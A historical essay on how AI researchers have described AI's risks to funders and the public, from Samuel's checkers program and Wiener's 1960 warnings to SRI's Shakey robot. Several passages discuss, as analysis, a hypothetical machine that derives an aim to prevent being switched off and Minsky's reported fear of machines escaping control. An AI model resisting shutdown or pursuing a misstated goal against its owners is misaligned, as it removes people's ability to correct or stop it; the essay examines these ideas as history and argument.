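# How AI researchers have presented the risks of AI to funders and the public

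## What researchers say about AI's risks, and who pays them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines and programs for tasks that otherwise require human intelligence, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or planning a route. Researchers seldom have the money to pay for this work themselves, so they rely on companies, government agencies, philanthropists and investors. Most funders want a description of the work before they pay. AI can do harm as well as good, and the possible harms range from a household machine injuring a child to, in the view of some researchers, human extinction. Researchers seeking funding must therefore decide how much to say about these dangers, knowing that their choice may affect whether they get the money.

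*Benign framing* presents AI, or a piece of AI research, as harmless or under control. *Cautionary framing* emphasizes the serious harms that the AI or research might cause. Neither is inherently dishonest, since some AI is harmless and some warnings are sound. *Hype* is a claim of benefit or danger that is stronger than the evidence supports.

In an invented case, a university laboratory has written software that steers a small wheeled robot through a home it has never entered. The robot has no camera. It measures distances with a lidar, a sensor that times reflected laser light, and uses them to draw a floor plan, which it sends to the laboratory's server. In 100 trial runs in unoccupied flats, it reached the right room 93 times. Five times it stopped and waited for help. It also drove into a glass door once, and once into a doll that the team had laid on the carpet to stand for an infant.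 The team expects the same software would steer a small military vehicle through an unfamiliar building, but has not tested this. The laboratory now needs money, and it describes the project to a defence agency, a science council (a public body that pays for civilian research), an investor and a newspaper.

This section uses four labels for researchers' statements about AI's risks. A *true* statement fits the facts and includes everything the reader needs to make a decision. A *selective* statement fits the facts but omits something the reader needs. A *misleading* statement is literally accurate but leads a reasonable reader to believe something untrue. A *false* statement contradicts the facts.

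### The funders

Estimates of how much AI research each kind of funder pays for depend on what is counted. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) counted the funders acknowledged in papers at ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, 61% of the papers acknowledged funding, about 10% from large technology companies and 51% from public or non-profit bodies. These figures may understate the companies' share, because a researcher employed by a company may need no grant and so have no funder to acknowledge. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) counted employers as well as grants in 100 of the most cited papers at two major conferences, and found ties to companies in 79% of those from 2018 and 2019. The sample is small and limited to highly cited papers, so it doesn't represent the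 whole field, but it suggests that companies pay for much more of the influential work than the acknowledgements show.

Companies have a reason to avoid publicity about the risks of their products, since it could frighten customers and attract regulators. Their engineers would still want to know about those risks, even if their sales staff would rather not draw attention to them. The evidence does not clearly show that company funding leads researchers to write less about harm. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that industry-led papers were no worse than academic ones at considering social impacts. It also reports that authors did not sufficiently disclose conflicts of interest, and readers cannot allow for a funder's influence if they don't know who the funder is.

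Officials at government agencies spend public money, and they fear wasting it or having to explain a scandal. Their hopes vary by agency. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, studied 7,187 documents in which the US Department of Defense invited research proposals between 2007 and 2023. Many of the calls were for basic research, meaning research without a particular application in mind. Yet a 2024 call for a faculty fellowship offered money for "blue sky" work while requiring a relation to "long-term national security needs". An Army call for basic research on lidar, the sensor in the invented robot, mentioned the targeting of field artillery as a possible use. Widder and colleagues also describe a recurring move they call "one small problem". The writers of a call praise the progress so far, then name an obstacle as the reason for spending more. Widder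 and colleagues argue that the label "basic" gives researchers "moral wiggle room", a way to think of their work as unconnected with war. Their reading of selected calls is interpretive, and because the calls record what officials hope to receive, they are not evidence of what researchers wrote back.

Defence officials do ask about risk. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, assesses every proposed programme with the *Heilmeier Catechism*, a list of eight questions that includes "Who cares?", "How much will it cost?" and "What are the risks?" The agency introduces the list by talking about taking big risks for big rewards, so the question about risks probably means how the project might fail. The robot team could therefore answer truthfully that lidar has trouble with glass, without mentioning the people inside the building.

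A philanthropist may fund AI research because of the danger. Some donors want to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Others care about privacy or weapons. Applications that emphasize risk appeal to these donors. For example, a donor worried about military robots might pay a laboratory to find out how easily an army could adapt its software. The application would then open with the software's potential military use, which the team would rather keep out of the newspaper. Such donors also worry that the danger is imaginary, or that their money will speed up what it was meant to prevent.

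Investors want growth, but they also have a legal right to some candour, which other funders have to secure through questions and contracts. In the United States, a company that sells shares to the public must disclose its *risk factors* in its securities filings, and even the founders of a small private firm may not deceive their investors. Risk factors are dangers to the business or its shareholders, however, so an injury to an infant would appear in a filing as a lawsuit or a recall.

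### One robot described to four readers

Here is what the laboratory might write.

| Reader | Sentence | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence agency | "We expect the software to guide a vehicle through an unmapped building, but have tried it only on a small robot in flats." | True | It gives both the expectation and the lack of a test. |
| Defence agency | "This is basic research with no application in view." | False | The team has two applications in view. |
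| Science council | "The robot reached the right room in 93 of 100 runs, stopped in five and hit something in two." | True | The panel can judge the method from it. |
| Science council | "Robots that find their own way could help older people to live at home for longer." | Misleading | Perhaps they could, but a panel will assume that the team has some evidence about older people. |
| Investor | "The robot succeeds in 93% of runs." | Selective | It omits the collisions, on which the cost of insurance and lawsuits may depend. |
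| Investor | "The robot has never hurt anyone." | Misleading | Nobody was living in the flats, and the robot hit the doll. |
| Newspaper | "It has no camera." | Selective | It omits the floor plans on the server. |
| Newspaper | "It is a clever little helper that cannot harm anybody." | False | It drove into a stand-in for an infant. |
| Newspaper | "We have built the guidance system of a killer robot." | False | The team has built no weapon and has tried the software on no military vehicle. |

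Some of these labels are open to dispute. For example, "It has no camera" is selective in a list of specifications, but misleading as a reply to a reader who asks whether the robot records anything about her home. The right label depends on the words, who is reading them and what that person is trying to decide. The last two sentences in the table are both hype, although one reassures and the other alarms.

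A further difficulty appears only when the rows are compared. Even if the laboratory removes everything false and misleading, it can still tell the defence agency only about the vehicle and the newspaper only about the helper. The newspaper's readers then don't learn that the gadget in the photograph will have military uses. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether it is morally acceptable for a researcher to fit the message to the funder in this way.

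### Exaggeration and silence

The sentence about older people has many real counterparts. In *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact*, Chubb and Watermeyer studied the statements of expected benefit that British and Australian funders then required of applicants. They interviewed 50 academics (the count is from the University of York's *CRESJ PhD research in the news*, 2016), several of whom admitted to embellishment. In The Conversation's *Academics admit feeling pressure to embellish possible impact of research*, they quote one British professor: "Would I believe it? No. Would it help me get the money? Yes." The interviewees came from fields across the arts and sciences, and 50 people cannot establish how common the practice is, but their answers do show that some applicants embellish knowingly.

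The best figures on whether promotional language helps win funding come from medicine. *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype)* (Millar, Batalo and Budgell, 2022) examined the abstracts of 901,717 successful applications to the US National Institutes of Health and found that 130 promotional adjectives had become more frequent between 1985 and 2020. Because it covered only successful applications, it could not show whether the adjectives helped. *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) covered more than 11,000 proposals, both funded and rejected. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder, promotional words made up 1.02% of the text in funded proposals and 0.98% in rejected ones. The gap is tiny, but after allowing for the applicant's record and other differences, the researchers estimated that the chance of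 funding rose from 14% among the least promotional proposals to 22% among the most promotional.

This is an association, and part of it has an innocent explanation. In *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science*, Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) found that proposals with more promotional words also tended to combine earlier research in more unusual ways, so an applicant who writes "unprecedented" may be right. Counting promotional words therefore measures enthusiasm, which is hype only when the evidence doesn't support it.

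AI researchers have a special reason to be wary of overpromising, because their field has been through *AI winters*, periods when funding fell sharply after researchers failed to deliver what they had promised. Historians of the field usually place one in the 1970s and another from the late 1980s into the early 1990s. Memories of these winters can make researchers more modest about what AI will do. They can also make warnings about very powerful machines unwelcome, because such warnings, like grand promises, rest on the premise that these machines are coming.

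For a long time, AI researchers usually left possible harms out of their papers. Birhane and colleagues found that 98 of the 100 papers they examined, drawn from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, made no reference to possible negative effects; one mentioned them and one discussed them. These omissions should not be counted as presenting AI as benign, because most of the papers barely discussed society at all, and 68% mentioned no social need that the work might serve. The researchers were writing for other specialists, who wanted to know whether the method performed well.

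Conference organisers have since changed what they ask for. NeurIPS, one of the two conferences in that sample, now has authors complete a checklist. The copy printed with *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) includes a question on whether the paper discusses both positive and negative impacts on society, and authors who answer that it does not apply must explain why. The guidelines accept that much research is far from any use, but tell authors to point out any "direct path" to a harmful one. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), a largely mathematical paper, gives a typical-looking reply. It warns that somebody might cite its results as proof that a system is reliable instead of testing it, which is a specific and sensible worry. It adds that people could misuse more capable models, but that any path from its own work to such misuse is "indirect". That may well be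 true, but the word also satisfies the guideline, and a reader cannot tell from the form how hard the authors looked for a direct path.

### Motive and truth

The fact that a researcher who plays down a danger has a grant at stake does not show that the danger is real. Some people doubt that there will ever be *superintelligence*, AI much more capable than humans across most intellectual tasks. It does not yet exist. In *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, Seth Baum (2018), who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, separates two reasons for expressing such doubt in public. *Intellectual scepticism* aims at a better understanding of the question, while *politicised scepticism* has some other aim, such as avoiding regulation. His model for the second is the tobacco industry, which spread doubt about the link between smoking and cancer to protect its sales.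 Baum uses "political" broadly, so the term need not involve parties or elections and also covers a professor who voices doubt to protect a department's budget. He thinks that some AI researchers have done something similar.

He also cautions that the line is not always clear, because one statement can have both motives. Suppose the head of the robot laboratory tells the newspaper that fears about household robots are overblown. She believes it, and she would like the investor to read it. Her remark is then both intellectual and politicised, but her motives don't show whether household robots are dangerous. The evidence for that comes from the trials, where the doll counts against her claim and the 93 good runs count in its favour.

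A speaker's motive is a good reason to ask for data and, when there are none, to give the speaker's word less weight. This is why arguments about motive are especially common over superintelligence, which does not exist and so cannot be tested. Baum expects politicised doubt to be effective partly because the uncertainty is so hard to resolve.

Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that talk of a coming superintelligence has little to do with scientific consensus and comes "from particular corridors of power". The first claim, if correct, bears on whether to believe the talk, while the second bears on whom to question, since powerful people can be right for self-serving reasons. Experts can also find it uncomfortable to express doubt. In Tech Policy Press' *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, an artist who has sat in on policy and legal discussions recalls that people who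 raised doubts there apologised for sounding like sceptics.

*AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) endorses Baum's advice that honest sceptics consider how others will use their words, and decline some invitations to speak from organisers who want to use them for political ends. But when a careful sceptic declines, the organiser can usually find a less careful one.

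## Checkers, IBM and the computer that only obeys, 1947 to 1964

In the late 1940s the electrical engineer Arthur Samuel began writing a program to play checkers, partly to persuade a university's trustees to pay for a better computer. In *A.I. Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going*, the draft of a talk, Samuel (1983), then 81, recalled that he had moved to the University of Illinois in 1946 and wanted a computer for his calculations on electron tubes. A new dean got $110,000 from the trustees in less than a week, but the engineers soon realized that this would not pay for the machine they had in mind. They decided to build a lesser one quickly, do "something spectacular" with it, and then ask the trustees for more money.

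Samuel first thought of chess, but the mathematician Claude Shannon was already working on that, and a talk with him showed Samuel how hard it would be. Checkers looked easier, and a world championship match was due to take place in a neighbouring town the following spring. The group planned to finish the computer and the program within a few months, challenge the winner and beat him. "This would give us the publicity that we needed," Samuel wrote, and added, "How naive can one be?" Nearly two years later he had a program, but the computer was still a paper design. He left for IBM in 1949. Illinois later found government money and built its computer, the Illiac.

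The planned match was a *demonstration*, a working system shown to an audience to persuade them of something about AI. The trustees would not have needed to understand the program, only to hear that it had beaten a champion. Nothing in Samuel's account suggests that anyone expected them to find such a machine alarming. He was writing more than thirty years later, and he warned in the same draft that people tend to remember what they should have thought at the time. But the story makes him look foolish, which is some reason to believe it.

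### Games at IBM

Samuel's new employer, IBM, "did not take kindly" to an engineer who played games on company time, he recalled, so he did much of the work on his own. He made the project more respectable by adding a learning feature. He got time on the machines because his program could run indefinitely, which made it a useful test of new computers. The crews who tested the IBM 704 worked two shifts a day and let him have the machines from 11 at night until 7 in the morning. Once he kept four running for most of the night.

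The program could not examine every possible continuation of a game. Burck (1964), in the Fortune article *Will the computer outwit man?*, put the number of choices at 10⁴⁰. Instead, the program looked some moves ahead and scored each position it might reach. In simplified form, the score was a weighted sum, *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + …, in which each *f* measured a feature of the position, such as an advantage in pieces or freedom to move, and each *w* set how much that feature counted. The program learned by storing positions it had met with their outcomes, and by adjusting how it scored positions from experience. Samuel therefore wrote the rule for changing the scores but did not choose the values it produced. The program was soon beating him. In 1962 it also beat Robert Nealey, a self-described checkers master, although IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* acknowledges that the program's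 later record against people was mixed.

Two other IBM researchers had similar projects. Alex Bernstein wrote a chess program for the 704. Herbert Gelernter, a young physicist, wrote a program that searched for proofs of geometry theorems, starting from the facts the user entered. Nathaniel Rochester, who had designed an earlier IBM computer, the 701, oversaw all three projects. *Human Ambivalence Toward AI*, an article from National Chengchi University in Taiwan, describes how coverage in the New York Times and Scientific American made the three programmers famous and led readers to wonder when machines would defeat humans.

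### The sales campaign

The best-known account of what happened next comes from Pamela McCorduck's history of AI, *Machines Who Think* (1979), in passages that NCCU quotes. IBM's official reason for letting Bernstein use an expensive computer for chess, she wrote, was that success would show business people that computers could handle problems as hard as their own. But at a meeting, stockholders asked the company's president, Thomas Watson Jr., why he was wasting money on games. Sales executives feared that customers would find the machines too threatening to buy, so they set out to portray the computer as "nothing more than a quick moron". They made a slogan of a remark by Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century mathematician, that a machine can do only what people tell it to do.

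The stockholders complained that the programs were too trivial to deserve the money, while the sales executives found them impressive enough to frighten people. The campaign presented computers as harmless, an odd choice for a company, since it played down the product to sell it.

This story may not be entirely reliable. McCorduck relied heavily on interviews, and the passages that NCCU quotes name none of the sales executives. Garvey (2018), a scholar of science and technology, observes that histories of AI come mostly from insiders and developers, and cites McCorduck's as an example. IBM's own account mentions neither angry stockholders nor frightened customers, but a company celebrating its past would be unlikely to dwell on them. Accounts also differ on what frightened IBM's customers. McCorduck blamed the programs, while IT Jungle (2014), a trade publication, attributes their fear to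 the news that Rochester brought back from the 1956 Dartmouth conference, the summer meeting that gave AI its name.

There is better evidence that IBM tried to reassure the public. The historian Ensmenger (2010) traces its efforts back to the early 1950s, before Bernstein and Gelernter had produced their programs. He gives the example of *Desk Set*, a film comedy that IBM helped to make, in which office staff fear that a computer will replace them. The film treats their fear as amusingly naive, and the computer, "Emmy", proves no match for the heroine. This fear was about office work and did not depend on game programs. *Fortune* had written of "office robots" that would eliminate the human element. The game programs most likely added to a worry that IBM's sales staff already had.

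It is much harder to say what ended the research. NCCU, citing Daniel Crevier's 1993 history, reports that Watson lost patience and that IBM suspended its AI projects and concentrated on faster computing. NCCU also says that Samuel left for IBM's competitors in Europe, which is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. The IEEE Computer Society's *Arthur Lee Samuel* lists him at IBM until 1966 and then at Stanford, and Burck described him in 1964 as a consultant to IBM's director of research. His program was still playing in public in 1962, so the checkers work, at least, continued after the supposed suspension. Bernstein became a psychiatrist and Gelernter went back to physics, but each man's change of career could have been either a cause or a result of his project ending.

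In McCorduck's account, the stockholders complained about cost. The fear she described explains an advertising campaign, but that does not show that it also closed a laboratory. IBM could have decided to put the money into faster machines without either motive. Cost and strategy therefore look like safer explanations than fear, although none of these accounts includes a budget or meeting minutes that would settle the matter.

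Another story about the checkers program is unproven. In it, IBM's president predicts that a demonstration will raise the company's stock by 15 points, and the stock then rises. Accounts differ on the date of the demonstration, so nobody can look up the price. Even if the stock did rise, that would not show that investors bought it because of checkers.

### Wiener's warning

The checkers program also became evidence in an argument about whether machines were dangerous. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In December 1959 he lectured on automation to a scientific meeting in Chicago, and the journal Science published a version the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He began by attacking the idea that nothing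 can come out of a machine that nobody has put into it. He said people dismissed the danger because they inferred from this idea that they could always step in and change a machine's course. He argued that machines can exceed some of their designers' limitations and, in doing so, may be both effective and dangerous.

Wiener's argument starts from learning. A simple game-playing machine scores its moves with fixed weights and soon seems rigid to its opponent. A learning machine reviews the record of past games, calculates which weights would have fitted the wins better than the losses, and uses those from then on. Wiener reported that such a machine could beat its programmer at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, and that people who had played against it found its tactics original. He concluded that it had escaped the "completely effective control" of its maker. The word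 "completely" matters, because Samuel could always switch his program off, though he could no longer choose its strategy or reliably foresee its moves.

Wiener then argued that machines may act too fast for people to prevent damage. He accepted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but this is no help if they understand it only after the damage is done. By the time a driver reacts, the car may already have hit the wall. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but send him no information about his position, so he cannot stand up. Similarly, a person may have an off switch within reach but not know until too late that it is needed.

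Wiener also warned about giving a machine a badly stated purpose. A bottle factory programmed for maximum production may bankrupt its owner by making bottles that nobody will buy, before the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. His graver example was a learning machine that decides when to fire the weapons in a nuclear war. Nobody could train it on real wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win on points while sacrificing "national survival". Wiener wrote that when an action is too fast and irrevocable for people to intervene, they had better be sure that they have given the machine the purpose they really desire and not "a colorful imitation of it".

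Wiener ended his argument by comparing machines to slaves. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, he argued, but no slave can be completely both, and many clever Greek slaves must have ruled their Roman masters. He thought that as machines improved, the world came closer to the catastrophe the Victorian writer Samuel Butler had foreseen, in which machines dominate people.

Wiener urged caution without calling for an end to the research. He asked scientists to imagine where their work might lead and not to assume that faster was always better. He did not claim that the machines of 1960 were about to take over, and he expected the brain to remain superior at some level for a long time.

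He formed these views independently of IBM's program. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes an article he drafted for the New York Times in 1949, in which he predicted that machines would do what people ask and "not what we ought to ask them to do". The newspaper never printed it. By 1960 his warnings were making headlines, including "Machines That Think Held Evil".

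### Samuel's reply

Samuel, then at IBM, answered in Science that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces passages from his reply. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have belong to the programmer, who either specified them in advance or supplied the rules from which the machine derived "subsidiary intentions". Samuel thought that anyone who believed otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

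Samuel's checkers program illustrates what he meant. It might give up a piece to capture two. Nobody wrote an instruction to sacrifice that piece at that moment, but the move follows from the aim of winning and from rules that Samuel wrote, so there is no need to assume the program has wishes of its own. This seems right as an account of where the move came from.

But Samuel's argument does not answer the example of the bottle factory. The owner asks for maximum production and the machine provides it. The machine has no will and every bottle can be traced to his instruction, yet he still goes bankrupt. The claim that a machine does only what it is told is reassuring only to people who can say precisely what they want. Wiener's conclusion can hold even if all of Samuel's premises are true, because Wiener was worried about a machine doing exactly as it is told by somebody who has told it the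 wrong thing.

Obedience also doesn't solve the problem of speed. In Burck's article, Samuel explained that the computer beat him because its memory and speed let it do in a few seconds an analysis that would take a person years, and that it used no technique unknown to man. He offered this as a reason not to regard the computer as superior. But his explanation is also very nearly Wiener's premise, since an operator who needs years to check what a machine worked out in seconds cannot check it before the machine acts.

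Samuel's objection to the comparison with slaves is stronger. A clever slave may come to rule his master because he has wishes of his own, but Wiener never explained how a machine would acquire any, and intelligence alone does not obviously give it a reason to disobey. Samuel's own notion of subsidiary intentions allows a reply. A sufficiently capable factory program, instructed to maximise production, might derive the further aim of preventing anybody from switching it off. It would then resist its owner without having a will in Samuel's sense. But Wiener didn't make this argument, and as he left it the comparison is the weakest part of his case.

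Samuel and the sales campaign both relied on Lovelace's remark, but Samuel did not think that computers were morons. In the abstract of *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), a paper written at IBM, he called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In the paper itself, which he quoted in his 1983 draft, he predicted machines that could outperform people in most forms of mental activity. The sales executives tried to calm their customers by playing down what the machine could do, while Samuel based his reassurance entirely on human control.

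By 1964 Samuel had developed this argument further. He told Burck that the limits of the computer lay in man, because a person has to be smarter than a machine to instruct it in being smart. Programs would one day rewrite their own rules, and would even tell one machine how to design a more powerful one, but only after people had shown them how, so control would grow along with understanding. His checkers program is an awkward case for this view, because it shows that someone can understand a learning procedure without knowing what it will produce. Samuel understood how the program learned, but he could not play as well as it did or predict its play.

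Samuel did allow one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of people. He thought it about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck supported him with an estimate by others that copying the brain would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents per cell and 1 cent per connection. That total is wrong, because Burck's own figures of 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each give about $10 billion. Even with 10,000 connections per cell, the highest number he mentioned, the cost would be about $1 trillion, a millionth of the printed figure. That was still far too much for anyone to spend in 1964, but the error gave readers a very poor idea of how remote the possibility was.

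Other researchers in the article made bolder claims about what computers could do. Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology stood by his 1957 prediction that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Burck also reported a warning, recently published in Science by two academics, David Johnson and Arthur Kobler, that military computers might react so fast that the people nominally in charge would have no time to judge. He found the warning useful but one-sided, because it rested on supposition rather than experience. He trusted competition to punish any business that handed its judgement over to a machine. According to a footnote, many researchers shuddered at the phrase "artificial intelligence" because it aroused irrelevant emotions. Like IBM's sales staff, they worried about how the subject sounded to outsiders.

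### Samuel's motive

Samuel's reply suited IBM, and one newspaper ran the headline "IBM Experts Say Electronic Brains Offer No Threat To Taking Over Man's World", which Freethink reproduces. But there are signs that he believed what he said. By his own account, he was willing to defy the company. IBM had hired him to rescue its vacuum-tube factory, and he was nearly fired for telling its management to abandon tubes for transistors.

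Samuel still held this view long after he had left IBM. In March 1981 he sent comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers to P. R. Masani, a mathematician at the University of Pittsburgh (Samuel, 1981). He admitted in the covering letter that he had found it hard to disagree with Wiener so much and still write a satisfactory review. In one version, *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel, 1981), he accused the later Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and called his fears largely unjustified. In another he complained that Wiener's followers were "flaying the computer for man's failings". These comments make it unlikely that he was merely repeating IBM's position, though they do not prove that IBM had no influence on him in 1960, since people grow attached to positions they have defended in print.

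The complaint about man's failings also suggests that the two men agreed more than Samuel thought. Samuel approved of Wiener's earlier remark that the dangers of the machine were those of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", but believed that Wiener had since abandoned it. Yet such a shortcoming ruins the owner of the bottle factory. U.S. News & World Report asked Wiener in *Machines Smarter Than Men?* whether computers might get the upper hand, and he answered that the danger was real and that it was "essentially intellectual laziness". Both men blamed people, but Samuel concluded that the machine was not at fault, while Wiener concluded that people should be careful with it.

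Samuel thought that later events had proved him right. Yet in the 1983 draft, he complained about sponsors' short deadlines and lamented that computers had still not learned to learn. He wrote that his 1963 predictions were nearly as far from coming true as when he made them. Wiener had warned chiefly about learning machines, so if hardly any existed by 1981, the absence of a disaster did little to test his warning.

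## Promises to military and state funders, 1966 to 1987

According to McCorduck, IBM's sales executives calmed their customers by making the computer sound stupid. Military funders had little reason to pay for a stupid machine. From the 1960s, the US Department of Defense funded much of the country's AI research, and researchers who wanted its money had to offer something an army or air force could use.

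### An automaton to count tanks

Charles Rosen headed a machine-learning group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract research organisation in California. According to DARPA's *Shakey the Robot*, he drew up a proposal in 1964 for a robot with abilities previously found only in science fiction. DARPA, then called ARPA, began supporting the work in 1966.

Cyberneticzoo's *1967*, a web page on the robot's history, reproduces the opening of "Application of Intelligent Automata to Reconnaissance", the version of the proposal that SRI presented in December 1965. SRI's long-range goal was a machine that could gather, process and transmit information in a "hostile environment" sometime between 1970 and 1980. The proposal answered a military request dated eight days earlier, but SRI had drafts going back to January, so the researchers had evidently settled on reconnaissance before the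 request arrived.

Peter Hart, one of the robot's builders, recalls in *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017) that Rosen also wanted a test bed for combining all the branches of AI, including vision, planning and language, for the first time. At a reunion described in IEEE Spectrum's *SRI's Pioneering Mobile Robot Shakey Honored as IEEE Milestone*, his colleague Nils Nilsson spoke less solemnly about the military purpose, saying that someone had in mind dropping the robot on a road in China and having it count tanks. The first contract brought in about $300,000 for some 18 months.

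SRI does not seem to have deceived anybody at this stage. It wrote that the programme would "ultimately" lead to reconnaissance machines, and that the first step would be a simple vehicle controlled by a large computer. The dates were optimistic, but an Air Force reader might not have found them absurd. In 1960 the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider had cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would do little militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. One robot could be both the scout the funder wanted and the laboratory the researchers wanted. Widder and colleagues found that much more recent calls for proposals also paired open-ended research with a military use.

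In these opening pages, SRI did not discuss any harm that an intelligent automaton might do. The only danger it mentioned was to the robot, from a hostile environment. SRI did not claim that the machine was safe, so it was silent about the machine's risks rather than presenting it as benign.

Researchers took some care over what to call their machines. The trade magazine Electronics (May 1967) reported that Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was working on what he liked to call a "visually controlled manipulator". Like the few other pioneers in the field, he generally avoided the word "robot" because of its sensational associations with science fiction. Hart suspects that SRI chose "automaton" for the same reason, though the introduction to its proposal uses "robots" freely. Researchers may have thought the word riskier to use with a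 journalist than with an Air Force research centre.

### What Shakey could do

The team called its robot Shakey because it shook as it moved. It was a rack of electronics on wheels, with a television camera, a laser rangefinder and bump detectors. Hart compared it to a washing machine. It had no arm and moved things by pushing them. A mainframe computer in another room did most of the computing, connected to the robot at first by a long cable and later by radio. Shakey operated in half a dozen rooms containing large blocks, painted so that the camera could pick out their edges.

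In the second version of the software, which the team wrote from about 1970, a program called STRIPS made the plans. For each action, STRIPS stored the conditions that had to hold beforehand and the facts that the action would make true or false. Suppose the goal is to have a box in the next room. The robot can push the box through the doorway, but only if it is beside the box and the door is open. If the robot is somewhere else, reaching the box becomes another goal. STRIPS worked backwards like this until it found an action the robot could take immediately. Another program, PLANEX, checked the results as the robot moved and replanned when something went wrong.

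The team invented a method called A* for choosing a route. It gives each point *n* on a possible route the score *f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*), where *g* is the distance travelled to reach *n* and *h* is an estimate of the remaining distance to the destination. The program always extends the route with the lowest score. If the estimate is never too high, the first complete route it selects is the shortest.

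This was original work, but the builders later described the robot itself modestly. In the abstract of *Shakey The Robot*, a collection of the project's reports, Nilsson (1984) credited it with a "limited ability to perceive and model its environment". The Computer History Museum, which now exhibits Shakey, calls it "not a practical tool". Edward Feigenbaum, an AI researcher at Stanford University, remembers it slowly and laboriously crossing one large room, and guesses that it travelled less than a kilometre in total.

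### The first electronic person

Life magazine described Shakey very differently in November 1970. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) described watching the robot roll down a corridor at about four miles an hour, looking into one office after another until it found a platform with a block on it. It could not climb the platform, so it fetched a ramp, nudged it into place, drove up and pushed the block off. At the speed Darrach gave, Shakey would have covered Feigenbaum's kilometre in less than ten minutes. Darrach also wrote that, with the right devices and instructions, it could travel about the moon for months without guidance from Earth.

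Darrach rejected the "soothing" view that a computer was only a glorified abacus, which was close to what IBM's sales staff had promoted. He quoted Minsky predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and within months it would educate itself to the level of a genius. Other researchers told Darrach that the prediction was perhaps wishful and that he should allow 15 years.

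Darrach's article was alarming as well as admiring. In his account, Minsky feared that machines designing better machines could start a spiral that "could get out of control", and that people might then survive only if the computers allowed it, perhaps as pets. When Darrach asked why nobody could simply unplug such a machine, Minsky replied that switching off a system that ran a country's defence or economy would be like cutting off its food supply. He also said that the Russians were only about three years behind and would have the country at their mercy with the system off. Wiener's concern was that an operator might switch a machine off too late, whereas Minsky described a country too dependent on its machine to switch it off at all.

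Darrach also asked about the Pentagon officials who were paying for most of the research. "I have warned them again and again," Minsky supposedly said, but they did not seem to understand. If the quotation is genuine, it is an early case of an AI researcher warning a funder directly about AI. Such a warning need not have put the money at risk, because a general who believed that the Russians were three years behind had as much reason to pay for more AI research as to worry about AI.

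The quotation may not be genuine, however. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, collected the evidence against the article. Minsky vehemently denied the prediction when he saw it in print and wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997 he called it "made up". Bertram Raphael, one of Shakey's builders, told McCorduck that many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context. He said the team was changing computers throughout Darrach's visit and never demonstrated anything for him. The article also misspelled the robot's name and gave Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald".

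Other evidence supports part of Raphael's story. Hart records that SRI replaced its computer in 1970. The feat with the ramp was real, but Cyberneticzoo dates photographs of it to October 1969, more than a year before the article appeared. Darrach may have worked from a film or a description and written as if he had been there.

Minsky's denial of the prediction is also plausible, because he had published longer forecasts. In 1961 he wrote that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved within a generation. Both forecasts were bold, but they allowed much more than three years. Later he said that he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy, who thought an intelligent system might take between four and four hundred years. Muehlhauser could not trace that remark to earlier than the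 late 1970s, so it is weak evidence of what either man believed in 1970. The reported warning to the Pentagon is harder to judge, because it comes from the same unreliable reporter but Minsky's rebuttal may not have covered it.

Many researchers in the field expected such a machine to take much longer than Darrach suggested in Life. He wrote that the experts he consulted all expected one, many of them in about 15 years. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and the largest group, 42%, in more than 50.

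Exaggeration of this sort can help a laboratory that did not ask for it. The builders felt that Darrach had tricked them, yet SRI's *Shakey the Robot* still mentions the label "first electronic person" when describing how the robot caught the public's imagination. None of the builders' recollections suggests that Darrach's article attracted or deterred funding.

### Visitors with other ideas

The team welcomed almost anybody who wanted to see the robot, and Hart's stories show how differently visitors saw it. A general asked, "Can you mount a 36-inch blade on that?" A teacher assumed the robot was a hobby and asked what the researchers' real jobs were. Trade unionists asked whether such machines would take away jobs, and Hart now thinks they were the most accurate in the long run.

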